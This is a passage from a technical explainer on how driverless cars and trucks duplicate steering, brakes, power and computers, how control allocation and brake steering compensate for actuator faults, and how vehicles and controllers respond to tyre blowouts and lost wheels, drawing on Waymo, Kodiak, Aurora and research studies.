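Klomp and colleagues list several ways to build redundant steering. One design uses two separate electric motors. A cheaper design uses a single motor with two independent sets of windings, the copper coils that produce its torque. Each set has its own power electronics, microcontroller, power supply and data connection. If one set fails, the other typically delivers about half the torque. That is usually enough at speed, because turning the wheels takes the most force when the car is standing still. But both sets drive the same shaft, gears and steering rack, so a mechanical jam disables both.

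An ordinary car's brakes already have two hydraulic circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. The only addition needed is a second powered source of brake pressure, with its own controller, to replace the driver's foot. Aurora's *Volvo’s first commercial autonomous truck for the U.S. highway market* uses brakes as its example of why an ordinary truck is unsuitable, since a secondary system must stop the truck unaided if the primary one fails.

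The steering, brakes and computers all need electricity, so the power supply is the most important thing to duplicate. Klomp and colleagues put the continuous demand of automated driving at more than 2 kW and warn that a car whose alternator has failed can drain its battery within 20 minutes. This fits the capacity of a typical 12-volt, 60 amp-hour car battery. It holds 0.72 kWh, enough for about 22 minutes at 2 kW even if it could be drained completely. In an ordinary car, one battery and one alternator feed everything through a branching network, so a fault near the source can cut power to every branch. Klomp and colleagues' design has two supply paths, each with its own energy store, so that either can run the steering, brakes and computer.

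The two power paths still need a link for charging, and a short circuit on one side could pull down the voltage on the other. An electronic switch therefore has to open the link within moments. Ordinary fuses may not protect against a partial short circuit, because they melt only when the current is large. In 2019, Klomp and colleagues expected electronic fuses to replace them for the critical parts. They still judged that their design with two voltage converters did not fully meet the target, because the converters and batteries failed too often. Parts may have improved since.

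A spare computer can either wait in reserve or share the work. Waymo (2020) described a secondary computer that would bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares its latest computer to two independent engines that normally run in parallel as one unit, with either taking over if the other has a fault. Sharing the work helps reveal faults quickly, whereas an idle spare can be broken for weeks without anyone noticing.

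### What Waymo and Daimler duplicate

Waymo publishes a list of the backups on its robotaxis. Torc, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, lists the redundant systems on the Freightliner Cascadia, a heavy truck that Daimler Truck has adapted for driverless use. Daimler Truck also describes more than 1,500 engineering requirements and a second set of electronically controlled systems for the truck.

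| Part | Waymo robotaxi | Freightliner Cascadia |
|---|---|---|
| Driving computer | Second computer | Not listed (Torc supplies the driving system) |
| Steering | Second motor with its own controllers and power | Several servo motors |
| Brakes | Full second system | Several controllers and a pneumatic backup |
| Electrical power | Independent sources for the critical systems | Continuous supply to all control modules |
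| Data network | Not listed | Second network |
| Motion sensors | Two inertial units that check each other | Not listed |
| Engine or drive motors, gearbox | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tyres, wheels, suspension | Not listed | Not listed |

Waymo also lists separate collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, which described an earlier version of the Cascadia with two steering motors, the truck's backup motor also receives the steering angle that the driving system requests. It therefore doesn't have to wait for the angle when it takes over.

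A vehicle may have a backup that isn't on a list of redundant systems. For example, the Jaguar I-PACE, the main car in Waymo's fleet for years, comes with a drive motor on each axle. Most heavy trucks have paired tyres except at the front, so if one tyre in a pair fails, the other is still there. The front tyres, which steer the truck, are single.

Other trucks are similar. Volvo Group's *The Volvo VNL Autonomous* lists seven redundant systems: steering, braking, communication, computation, power management, energy storage and vehicle motion management. The engine and gearbox are not among them. Aurora, whose driving system the truck uses, does include propulsion among the core systems it describes as redundant. A diesel truck has one engine and one gearbox, so the propulsion redundancy is presumably in the electronics that control them.

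Kodiak's trucks have three brake actuators, which the driving system controls at the same time, and two steering actuators from the supplier ZF, according to The Robot Report. If the first steering actuator fails, the truck switches to the second, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had the advantage of designing its vehicle from scratch. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) reported that the vehicle has two batteries and two drive motors and can run on one of either. This is the more cautious choice for the drive system because it protects against a failure that is classed as minor in the ISO 26262 table but can leave passengers stranded in a live lane. Tyres and wheels still have no backup on any of these vehicles, as there seems to be no practical way to provide one for a rolling wheel.

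### When one cause disables both

Suppose a vehicle has two steering channels, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a hundred times better than the 10⁻⁸ target. Now suppose that 1% of the failures have a cause that hits both channels, such as a software bug or a short circuit in a shared cable. The rate of losing both from such causes is

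0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

If 1% of failures disable both channels at once, which engineers call common-cause failure, the combined failure rate is ten times the target and a thousand times what the first calculation suggested. To meet the target, no more than 0.1% of failures could be shared. Estimates for pairs of identical electronic channels commonly run from about 1% to 10%, so 1% is not a pessimistic assumption.

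If 4,488 robotaxis, the size of Waymo's fleet in its November recall, each drove ten hours a day, they would cover about 16 million hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 1.6 cars a year would lose both steering channels. At 10⁻¹⁰, it would happen about once in 600 years. The rates are invented, but the comparison shows why separating the two channels is often more useful than making each one more reliable.

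Klomp and colleagues distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Homogeneous redundancy uses identical parts, such as two identical sets of steering windings, which are simpler to build and maintain. It protects well against random failures, such as a transistor burning out, but poorly against design and manufacturing flaws, because both parts have the same flaw and may meet the conditions that trigger it at the same moment. Diverse redundancy uses different kinds of parts and resists such flaws better. The Cascadia's pneumatic backup for its electronic brake controllers looks like an example.

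Software is the hardest part to make redundant, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. It is unclear from Waymo's post how much the programs on its two halves differ, though its independent collision-avoidance systems should help. Zoox has a separate collision checker with its own perception software, which can veto the main system's planned path, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The checker mainly guards against errors of judgement, but it also covers some faults in the main software.

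The 10⁻¹⁰ figure also counts only failures that happen in the same hour, which assumes that somebody notices the first one. Suppose the backup is idle and a technician tests it every 1,000 hours. If it fails, the failure will go unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The chance that the backup is dead at any given moment is then 500 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.5%, and the rate at which the main channel fails while the backup is dead is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is five times the target, even with no shared cause of failure. Testing the backup every ten hours, roughly once per working day, cuts the rate to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A start-up check costs much less than a third steering motor and reduces the risk more in this case.

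Engineers look for shared causes of failure with methods such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. If the same connector appears on both branches of the tree, the two channels are not independent. Waymo (2020) lists fault tree analysis among its methods. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) describes a process under ISO 26262 that covers mechanical, environmental and calibration failures as well as electronic ones. Outsiders have little information with which to check such work. Zoox applies integrity ratings to its vehicle but does not publish the overall risk figure its fleet achieves, according to The Next Web.

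### Control allocation

One actuator can substitute for another because a car has more actuators than it strictly needs. A planner specifies a braking or driving force, a sideways force and a yaw moment, which the four brakes and the steering can supply in many combinations. Control allocation is the calculation that divides the required forces and yaw moment among the available steering, brake and drive actuators.

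The calculation uses an effectiveness matrix, usually written B. Each column shows how much one newton from one actuator contributes to each desired total. Here is B for a simple car with its wheels 0.8 m from the centreline and its front axle 1.4 m ahead of the centre of mass. A positive yaw moment turns the nose left.

| | Front-left brake | Front-right brake | Rear-left brake | Rear-right brake | Front steering |
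|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leftward force | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yaw moment (N·m) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

If u is the list of actuator forces and v the list of wanted totals, the computer looks for a u that satisfies

v = Bu, with u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The limits matter as much as the matrix. A brake can't push a car forwards, a motor has a maximum torque, and no tyre can exceed the friction coefficient times its load. When no u within the limits gives exactly the wanted result, the computer settles for the closest one. A common way to define this is to minimise

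‖W(Bu − v)‖² + γ‖u‖²

The first term is the error in the vehicle's response, weighted by W, which sets how much each error counts. The second, scaled by a small factor γ, penalises using the actuators more than necessary.

Suppose the front-left brake on a 1,500 kg car stops working while the planner wants 6,000 N of braking, or 4 m/s². The computer sets the first column to zero. The rear-left tyre can supply only 2,000 N, because braking shifts weight off the rear wheels. The computer could match it with 2,000 N on the right, which keeps the car straight but cuts the braking to 2.7 m/s². From 20 m/s (45 mph) the car would then need 75 m to stop instead of 50 m. Or the computer could put 4,000 N on the right, which gives full braking but also a yaw moment of 1,600 N·m to the right. To cancel the moment, the steering has to make the front tyres push left and the rear tyres push right at about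 570 N each, which is a small demand on a dry road. The better choice depends on whether there is a stopped car 60 m ahead, and the weights in W should reflect that.

Losing the steering is much worse. Setting the last column to zero leaves a row of zeros for sideways force, so no combination of brakes can push the car sideways directly. The brakes can only turn the car's body, which makes the tyres meet the road at an angle and produce sideways force a moment later and less precisely than steering would.

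A jammed actuator is different because it keeps producing an unwanted force. The computer subtracts that force's effect from v and commands the healthy actuators to produce the rest. This works only if the detection software has measured the jam correctly. The limits also depend on an estimate of grip. If the estimate is for a dry road and the road is wet, the computer will command forces that the tyres can't deliver.

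### Steering with the brakes

If the left brakes pull 3,000 N harder than the right ones, and each wheel is 0.8 m from the centreline, the yaw moment is

3,000 × 0.8 = 2,400 N·m

to the left. Every car with stability control already has the valves and pumps to do this, so steering by braking needs little or no extra hardware.

How sharply the car turns depends on what the front wheels do. If the steering motor has gone limp, the front wheels swing to follow the direction of travel, much like the castors on a shopping trolley, and produce almost no sideways force. The rear tyres have to hold the whole car in the bend, and because they sit behind the centre of mass, their force also tries to turn the nose back out. Leaving aside any effect of the brakes on the front wheels' angle, the radius R of the tightest bend is

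R = bmv² / M

where b is the distance from the centre of mass to the rear axle (1.4 m here), m the mass, v the speed and M the yaw moment. At 65 mph, 2,400 N·m gives a radius of about 740 m. The car could not hold a freeway bend of 400 m until it had slowed to about 48 mph. At 30 mph it could manage about 160 m, which is enough for a gentle bend but not for a street corner.

The suspension affects how well a car can steer by braking. On some cars, braking one front wheel pulls the steering towards that side, which helps the car turn. The effect depends on the scrub radius, the distance on the ground between the steering axis and the middle of the tyre's contact patch. In the vehicle tests that Klomp and colleagues review, a large positive scrub radius (the axis meets the road inside the contact patch) and a small caster angle (the backward tilt of the steering axis) allowed the sharpest turns.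 In one test with hard braking on the left side only, the car followed a wider curve when the driver let go of the steering wheel than when the driver held it straight. Many cars have a small or negative scrub radius so that uneven braking won't pull on the steering. This helps ordinary drivers but makes braking less effective as a backup for steering.

Steering by braking also slows the car. With the right brakes released, 3,000 N of braking force on the left wheels slows a 1,500 kg car by 2 m/s², which stops it from 65 mph in about 210 m. If the drive motors hold the speed instead, they have to supply 87 kW, all of which becomes heat in the left brakes. One minute of that would put about eight times as much heat into them as a full stop from 65 mph. Klomp and colleagues warn that prolonged use can overheat friction brakes, so the method is best suited to steering the car to a stop.

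Braking one side of the car also uses up grip on that side. The two left tyres of this car carry about 7,400 N between them. At μ = 0.5 they can produce 3,700 N in total, so by the friction circle they have about 2,100 N of sideways force left while they brake with 3,000 N. At μ = 0.3 they can't reach 3,000 N, and the largest yaw moment is about 1,800 N·m. On ice it is about 600 N·m. Cornering reduces the grip on the braking side slightly further, because it shifts weight off the inner wheels, which are the ones braking.

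Steering by braking works least well when the steering jams at an angle. On a mid-sized car, the tyres on one axle produce roughly 1,400 N of sideways force per degree of slip angle. Front wheels stuck 1° off centre create a yaw moment of about 1,950 N·m, so the 2,400 N·m from the brakes can cancel a jam of only about 1.2°. A 2° jam would need a braking force difference of about 4,900 N, which is possible on a dry road but impossible at μ = 0.5. Klomp and colleagues therefore say that the ordinary steering system has to fail silent for steering by braking to work. The steering failure also must not disable the brakes, so the two systems should not share a power supply.

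They report a more encouraging test for trucks, in which a three-axle heavy vehicle steered itself through a double lane change at 60 km/h using only its brakes and followed the path reasonably well. The implications are less clear for a tractor with a loaded trailer, because the trailer can push the tractor into a jackknife when the tractor brakes unevenly.

### What researchers have tested

Stolte's survey is the best overview of research up to 2021 on substitution, where a vehicle compensates for a fault using other actuators. It covers 172 publications and excludes designs with a spare inside the actuator. Stolte sorts the faults into nine kinds, and some publications cover more than one.

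| Kind of fault | Publications |
|---|---|
| Drive or brake gives zero torque | 66 |
| Drive or brake has a reduced torque range | 54 |
| Drive or brake gives unintended torque | 15 |
| Wheel locks or spins | 6 |
| Steering stuck at or moving to an unintended angle | 35 |
| Steering gives zero torque | 23 |
| Steering has a reduced range of angles | 20 |
| Steering responds too slowly | 5 |
| Tyre blowout | 23 |

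Researchers have concentrated on faults that are easier to handle, such as an actuator that gives zero torque. That actuator drops out of the allocation, and the others share its work. A locked wheel is harder to handle. On dry asphalt it drags with perhaps 2,600 N, which makes a yaw moment of about 2,100 N·m, and its tyre no longer helps steer the car or resist a spin. Only six publications deal with locked or spinning wheels, although a seized brake or a jammed drive can cause these faults.

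The vehicles in these studies are also easier to control after a fault than most real ones. In 107 publications the car has a separate drive motor for each wheel, so the computer can drive or brake each wheel independently, but few cars on sale have this. Twelve publications use such motors to steer the front wheels when the steering has failed and left them loose. Only four use the brakes to do this, although nearly every car can brake its wheels individually. Stolte's survey also excludes vehicles with more than four wheels, so it doesn't cover heavy trucks, which now do most of the driverless driving at high speed.

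Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Eleven publications rely on tests with a real vehicle, and several more combine such tests with simulation. The manoeuvres differ in speed and sharpness between studies, so Stolte concluded that the methods could hardly be compared. The survey calls for a common set of tests and for researchers to look for the point at which each method fails. If a method completes a lane change at 80 km/h on a dry road, researchers still don't know whether it would fail at 85 km/h or only at 130 km/h.

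More recent work has filled in some of this by testing complete trucks. Aurora and Kodiak cause faults in them on purpose, and Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report* describes using closed tracks for repeatable tests that would be dangerous on public roads. Such tests show whether a particular truck copes with a particular fault, which a company needs to know before removing the driver, but they are less useful for comparing methods of control allocation. Kanthala and colleagues' bursting wheel could help with that comparison, at least for blowouts.

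The published vehicle tests leave a gap at highway speeds. The truck that steered with its brakes was travelling at 60 km/h (37 mph). Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 mph and may reach 75 mph when merging or overtaking, according to the safety report. A truck has about three times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 37 mph.

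## Tyre blowouts and lost wheels

Robotaxis have no backup for a tyre or wheel, and heavy trucks have none for the two single tyres that steer them. When a tyre bursts, the software has to keep the vehicle in its lane and stop it on the remaining tyres. Calculations and full-scale tests show that staying in the lane takes only a small steering correction on a straight, dry road. A burst is much more dangerous in a bend, under hard braking, or when the correction comes late.

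### The first two seconds

A burst tyre loses its air in 0.1 to 1 second. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Should a Vehicle Always Deviate to the Tire Blowout Side?*, modelled a 0.3 s burst on a 1,412 kg hatchback. The table gives their values for the tyre. The last row shows loads calculated from their formulas for a front tyre on a straight road.

| Property | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling radius | 325 mm | 217 mm |
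| Cornering stiffness | 55,000 N per radian | 5,500 N per radian |
| Rolling resistance coefficient | 0.018 | 0.54 |
| Load on the tyre | 4,380 N | 3,610 N |

After a blowout, a tyre's cornering stiffness, the sideways force it produces per unit of slip angle, falls sharply because the soft sidewalls no longer hold the tread in place. Its rolling resistance coefficient, the drag on the freely turning wheel divided by the load on it, rises thirtyfold because the flattened tyre flexes heavily with every rotation and absorbs energy.

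The load shifts because the wheel now sits 108 mm lower. The springs at the burst corner and at the diagonally opposite corner stretch and carry less, while the other two carry more. If the front and rear springs have stiffness Kf and Kr and the radius shrinks by ΔR, the load that each corner gains or loses is

ΔF = Kf·Kr·ΔR / 2(Kf + Kr)

which is about 770 N for this car.

Suppose the front-left tyre bursts. Its drag is 0.54 × 3,610, or about 1,950 N. The rear-left wheel adds 60 N, and the two right-hand wheels together produce 125 N, so the left side drags about 1,880 N harder than the right. Each wheel is 0.84 m from the centreline, which gives a yaw moment of

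1,880 × 0.84 ≈ 1,580 N·m

to the left. If the front wheels stay straight at 100 km/h (62 mph), the car settles within about half a second into a turn of 2° a second, with a sideways acceleration of about 1 m/s². A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane would cross the line about 1.5 s after the burst.

To cancel the yaw moment M, the front tyres have to push right and the rear tyres left, each pair with a force of M/L, where L is the distance between the axles. Here L is 3 m and the force is about 525 N, an eighth of what the intact front tyre can produce on dry asphalt. The burst tyre contributes very little, so the front wheels have to turn about 0.8° to the right, or about 12° at a steering wheel with a typical ratio of 15 to 1.

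Measured drag can be much lower or higher than in this model. *Deceleration Rates of Vehicles with Disabled Tires* (Koch, Beauchamp and Pentecost, 2017) collects earlier coast-down tests in which vehicles rolling on one flat front tyre slowed at 0.03 to 0.08 g. Most vehicles with four sound tyres slow at 0.024 to 0.048 g, so the flat tyre probably accounts for 0.05 g at most, compared with 0.14 g in the model. But two Ford Explorers slowed at about 0.25 g while the tread was tearing off a tyre, and they strayed further than vehicles in other tread-loss tests. These figures give roughly the following results for the hatchback.

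| Source of the drag | Drag | Yaw moment | Time to cross the line, wheels straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tyre, upper estimate from coast-down tests | 690 N | 580 N·m | 2.4 s |
| Li and colleagues' model | 1,880 N | 1,580 N·m | 1.5 s |
| Tread tearing off | 3,460 N | 2,900 N·m | 1.2 s |

Koch and colleagues also analysed 29 high-speed tests in which researchers had cut the tyres so that they would lose their tread, and sometimes their air. In the four newest tests, at 58 to 69 mph, the driver did not know which rear tyre would fail but kept the car on its path with less than 18° of steering. In one of these, the correction was small even though the loose tread wrapped round the axle and locked the wheel, leaving a skid mark about 27 m long.

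A car does not always pull towards a burst tyre, although earlier models predicted it would. Mechanics set the left and right wheels at a small angle to each other, called the toe angle, and the resulting sideways forces normally cancel. If the front wheels point outwards by 0.5°, the intact right tyre pushes the car to the right with about 480 N, and a burst left tyre can no longer balance that force. In Li and colleagues' simulations, this sent the car to the right after a front-left burst. They then burst the tyres of a 63 kg model car at 5 m/s. With the same toe angle, it drifted 0.72 m to the right over 23 m, compared with 0.64 m in simulation. A controller that calculated the direction of the pull only from which tyre had burst could therefore steer the wrong way, so it has to use measurements of the car's actual motion.

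### Front bursts, rear bursts and bends

A rear burst on this hatchback produces only about half the yaw moment of a front burst, because the rear tyres carry less weight. It is still often more dangerous because of how it changes the car's response to steering. The understeer constant K in the yaw-rate formula vδ/(L + Kv²) is about 0.0034 with four sound tyres, 0.010 after a front burst and just below zero after a rear one. At 100 km/h, a given steering angle therefore turns the car about half as sharply as normal after a front burst and about twice as sharply after a rear one. Software that kept its normal settings would correct too weakly after a front burst and too strongly after a rear one.

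These figures apply well below the grip limit, and tyres have less spare grip in a bend. Li and colleagues simulated a left-hand bend at 40 km/h, in which a front-left burst made the car run wide and a rear-right burst made it turn too tightly. The toe angle no longer affected the direction, because the 3° of steering outweighed it. The model car behaved the same way.

### Steer tyres and paired tyres on trucks

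Sixteen of the 18 tyres on a typical American tractor and trailer run in pairs, so if one bursts, its neighbour can carry some of the load until the truck stops. The two steer tyres run singly, and Wendel wrote in *Tire blowouts* that a truck with a burst steer tyre behaves like a different truck. Some fleets now replace the pairs with single wide tyres, which leaves no neighbouring tyre to take some of the load after a burst. *Objective Analysis of the Stability of an Extralegal Weight Tractor-Trailer Combination* (2014) reported that the use of these tyres was growing.

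*Blowout Resistant Tire Study for Commercial Highway Vehicles* (Bareket, Blower and MacAdam, 2000) gives the best count of what happens after a truck tyre bursts, though its data are old. It used police reports on trucks with tyre defects among the 14,768 trucks in fatal US crashes from 1995 to 1997. The reports described 52 bursts, of which 35 were on the front axle, 12 were on the drive or trailer axles, and five were on unknown axles. The driver lost control in every front-axle case except one, in which the truck was already parked. Drivers kept control in most of the 12 drive-axle and trailer-axle cases. Left-front bursts typically sent the truck into oncoming or adjacent traffic, and right-front bursts sent it off the road.

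This pattern overstates how often drivers lose control, since a truck whose driver kept it in lane after a steer-tyre burst would seldom appear in a file of fatal crashes. Bareket and colleagues review road tests from 1975 in which drivers, who knew the burst was coming, burst a steer tyre on a loaded five-axle truck at 50 mph on a straight road. They drifted only about 0.7 m on average within six seconds. They needed an average steering torque of about 31 N·m, with peaks near 80 N·m, and turned the wheel by up to about 180°.

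Trucks need this much steering partly because a burst steer tyre produces a large drag force. When the front axle carries 12,000 lb (5,400 kg), the load on each tyre is about 26,700 N. With the drag coefficients of 0.3 to 0.4 that truck simulations have used, the drag from a burst tyre is 8,000 to 10,700 N. This drag also turns the wheels towards the burst side unless something holds them, because the tyre touches the road outside the axis about which the wheel steers. A calculation that accompanied the 1975 tests gave a steering-wheel correction of 12° on a straight road and up to 200° in a curve, where the load on the outer tyres is already high.

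Cornetto, Bayan and colleagues (2013), in *Tractor-Semitrailer Stability Following a Steer Axle Tire Blowout at Speed*, ran a similar test at about 55 mph with a half-loaded trailer on dry concrete. They compared the result with simulations from two programs. One program had no burst model, so they modified its truck model to imitate a burst. They also adjusted some of the burst settings to bring the simulations closer to the test, which suggests that simulations of truck bursts need to be calibrated against a real test.

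Estimates of how often bursts cause truck crashes vary widely. Wendel cites an estimate by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US truck regulator, that tyre problems caused about 15% of truck-related crashes. Bareket and colleagues found bursts in 0.25% of truck crashes, or about 1.7 per billion miles. The larger figure presumably includes worn and under-inflated tyres, many of which never burst. The smaller figure is better founded for bursts alone, though it excludes bursts that did not lead to a crash.

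### Why hard braking can make it worse

Braking moves weight onto the front wheels. If the hatchback brakes at 6 m/s², about 1,525 N moves from the rear axle to the front, which is 30% of the rear axle's load. After a rear burst, the remaining rear tyre has to stop the car from spinning with less weight on it, and any braking it does leaves it less sideways grip because of the friction circle. After a front burst, braking presses the ruined tyre harder into the road. With a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.54, the extra load increases the yaw moment by about 340 N·m, or about a fifth.

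According to slides from a 2014 tyre-safety symposium held by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB (2014)), too much braking at the front likewise adds understeer, and too much at the rear adds oversteer. Li and colleagues also warn that heavy braking or excessive steering can pull the tyre off its rim and put the vehicle at risk of rolling over. A bare rim has little grip and can dig into the asphalt.

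Doing nothing can work for a moment after a blowout. *Simulation Tests of Biaxial Vehicle Motion after a “Tire Blow-Out”* (2005) cites earlier results in which the car's motion changed least when the driver neither steered nor braked. According to Bareket and colleagues, the tyre manufacturer Bridgestone taught truck drivers in its workshops to accelerate after a steer-tyre burst, and demonstrated on a fully loaded truck that this kept it in its lane. Power at the drive wheels offsets the burst tyre's drag and takes a little weight off the front axle.

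A driverless vehicle still has to stop. Coasting from 65 mph at 0.05 g takes about 860 m and a minute, during which the tyre may come apart. Braking at 2 m/s² takes about 210 m and 15 s, and needs about a quarter of the grip available on a dry road. A sensible sequence is to steady the vehicle, then brake gently, mainly with the wheels that help cancel the pull.

### Controllers for a burst tyre

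Ordinary lane-keeping software works by feedback. It measures how far the car has strayed from its line and steers back, so it reacts to a burst tyre only after the car has begun to drift. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on this delay in the 1990s, when engineers were planning automated highways on which cars would drive themselves. In *Theory and experiments of tire blow-out effects and hazard reduction control*, Patwardhan, Tomizuka and colleagues (1994) modelled a burst, designed a controller to compensate for it, and burst tyres on a real car to check the model.

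*Experimental Results of a Tire-Burst Controller for AHS* (Patwardhan, 1997) then used the model in reverse, to calculate the steering that would cancel the car's movement after a burst. The controller added this steering as soon as it detected a burst, an approach called feed-forward control. It approximated the steering signal with a simple filter, whose few constants depended on the curvature of the road and on which tyre had failed. In tests the car followed its lane even after a front tyre burst. Few of the later controllers have been tested at full size. Feed-forward control depends on prompt detection and a good model, and the toe-angle results show that a model can get even the direction wrong, so feedback has to correct the remaining errors.

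#### Steering and braking together

Most later designs use both the steering and the brakes. *A Novel IDS-based Control Design for Tire Blowout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews several that turn the front wheels and brake individual wheels at the same time. Some use H-infinity control, which keeps the effect of the worst disturbance within a set bound. This suits a blowout because nobody knows in advance exactly how much stiffness the tyre will lose.

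Liu and colleagues detected the burst from wheel speeds and used only the brakes to control the car. Their controller chose the braking that best balanced staying on course against braking effort, and in simulation it kept the car stable and shortened the stop. *Stability Control of Vehicle Emergency Braking with Tire Blowout* describes a system that picks its braking mode based on which tyre has failed and how the car is moving.

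Wheel speeds can mislead such systems. On Li and colleagues' model car, the wheel turned faster after its tyre burst, as expected from its smaller radius. On Koch and colleagues' full-size cars, the failed wheel typically turned slower than the car's speed implied, both while the tread was tearing off and afterwards. A detector that checked only for a faster wheel would have missed these failures.

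Model predictive control repeatedly calculates the best commands for the next few moments, within limits such as the available grip, and applies only the first of them before calculating again. After a burst, the software can update the tyre's properties and keep planning. Li and colleagues review one design, for an electric car with more actuators than it needs, that uses a "tube-based" version. It plans a path with enough margin on each side to absorb errors in the model, but uses less of the available grip as a result.

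#### Treating the burst as a jump

A detailed simulation of a burst divides a tenth of a second into many tiny steps and runs too slowly to help a moving car. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project by Arizona State University with General Motors that replaces those steps with a single jump in the vehicle's state. If a yaw moment M acts for a short time Δt on a car with rotational inertia I, the yaw rate changes by

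Δr = MΔt / I

A torque of 1,580 N·m acting on the hatchback for 0.1 s would change its yaw rate by about 0.1 radians per second, or 6° a second, if the other tyres did not resist. The on-board computer then uses the jump in yaw rate to identify the type of burst and predict the car's path.

Li and colleagues built a controller on this model. It steers and brakes smoothly most of the time and adds short, strong pulses of yaw moment from the brakes. In a simulated front-left burst at 100 km/h, the controller applied five pulses as the car neared its largest heading error, and the car stayed in its lane. Without the pulses, part of the car left the lane. The researchers assumed the controller had the values of the forces from the burst and the brakes could deliver the pulses almost instantly, but real brakes need time to build pressure. The commands also switched back and forth rapidly, which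 could be hard on real brakes. They left both problems for later work.

#### Stability control in a 2011 simulation

Adapting ordinary stability control to handle tyre bursts would need no new hardware. *A Fuzzy Control Algorithm for the Electronic Stability Program* (Piancastelli, Frizziero and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated version that used the standard sensors, brakes and throttle. The controller used fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "small" and "large" instead of exact thresholds. When it could not both correct the car's path and prevent a spin, it prioritised preventing the spin.

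In the worked example, the car took a right-hand bend of 100 m radius at 95 km/h, which needs a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s². The rear-right tyre burst after six seconds. Without the system, the car spun through about two full turns. With it, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel stayed below 2.5°, and the car strayed at most 0.8 m from its path.

Across all the simulations, the system prevented a spin after a rear burst and kept the car within 1 m of its path at speeds below 250 km/h. After a front burst it also prevented a spin but only halved the path error, and the car would still have hit the roadside barrier. The system does better after a rear burst because the front tyres can still hold the car in the bend, so it only has to stop the rotation. After a front burst the car lacks the sideways force that holds it in the bend, and braking single wheels can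 replace little of it.

Piancastelli and colleagues found no measured data on the friction of a burst tyre, so they tried values from 0.05 to 0.8. They also let the tyre deflate over three seconds, much slower than a violent burst. The contrast between front and rear is therefore more trustworthy than the 250 km/h limit.

### Kodiak's track test

In November 2022, Kodiak published a video of its self-driving truck bursting a steer tyre at a proving ground in Texas. According to Wendel, engineers first measured how well the software steered at different tyre pressures and adjusted it to match. They then drove the truck with a completely deflated steer tyre flopping off its rim. For the burst itself, they fixed a spike to a metal plate and placed it where the left steer tyre would pass.

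The truck was pulling a trailer at about 35 mph, and the person in the cab had their hands off the wheel. The spike deflated the tyre at once. The software detected the fault, steered to counter the pull, switched on the hazard lights and stopped in the lane. The truck moved less than 6 inches (15 cm) from the lane centre and came to rest 3.1 inches (8 cm) from it. A typical lane leaves about 55 cm on each side of the truck, so it used just over a quarter of that space. According to Trucking Dive, Kodiak ran eight tests and said that the truck consistently held its lane position.

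Kodiak ran the tests itself and published the deviation figures without the underlying data. No account mentions a test on a curve, where the steering correction would be many times larger than on a straight road, according to the 1975 calculation. The engineers chose the spot and the tyre for the blowout, and had tuned the software for that failure. The truck stopped in its lane to avoid dragging bare metal along the track. On a highway it would normally pull onto the shoulder, which means steering over to it with a ruined steer tyre.

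Speed is the largest gap in this evidence. Kodiak told the trade magazine HDT that it had simulated the burst at 65 mph and the truck stayed in its lane. The truck has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 35 mph. For the hatchback above, the same yaw moment causes about 1.6 times as much sideways acceleration at the higher speed. The human-driven tests at 50 and 55 mph suggest that a truck remains controllable on a straight road, so Kodiak's simulated result is plausible. But Cornetto and colleagues had to adjust their simulations to fit a real burst, and a simulation checked only at 35 mph could miss effects that appear at 65 mph.

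In July 2022, Aurora announced a highway-speed demonstration in which its system pulled over on a public road without human involvement. Trucking Dive gave damaged sensors as an example of the faults the system detected. Aurora's co-founder cited blown tyres as another reason such a system is needed, but pulling over with a failed steer tyre is much harder than pulling over with a failed sensor. Kanthala and colleagues' bursting wheel could help test the harder case, because it needs no spike in the road.

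### Punctures and lost wheels on public roads

Waymo's crash reports under the Standing General Order include tyre and wheel failures in ordinary service. In January 2024 one of its cars hit a rock at 35 mph in Phoenix, and the front-right tyre deflated immediately, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-7054* (2024). Nobody was hurt, but Waymo had to report the event because the car was towed. If a car had a puncture and drove itself to a depot, the event might not appear in the data.

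In 2025 Waymo reported three cases of a wheel coming off completely, in San Francisco (NHTSA's *Report 30270-9806* (2025)), Austin (NHTSA's *Report 30270-11003* (2025)) and Los Angeles (NHTSA's *Report 30270-11591* (2025)).

| City and month | Wheel | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, January | Rear left | 23 mph | The wheel hit a parked car and a parked motorcycle |
| Austin, May | Front left | 34 mph | The underside hit the road, and a passenger reported a minor injury |
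| Los Angeles, August | Rear left | 22 mph | The wheel rolled across the oncoming lanes and hit a kerb |

All three cars were 2024 Jaguar I-PACEs driving straight ahead in clear weather, with the automated system engaged and nobody at the wheel. All three lost a left-hand wheel, but that would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a shared cause.

The narratives leave out nearly everything about how the vehicles responded. They do not explain why the wheels came off or whether the software had detected any vibration beforehand. They also omit whether the car braked or steered, how far it travelled on three wheels, whether it stopped in a live lane, and what the passenger in Austin heard from the car or from Waymo's staff. The reports show that wheels come off driverless cars, but they provide almost no evidence of how well the software handles it.

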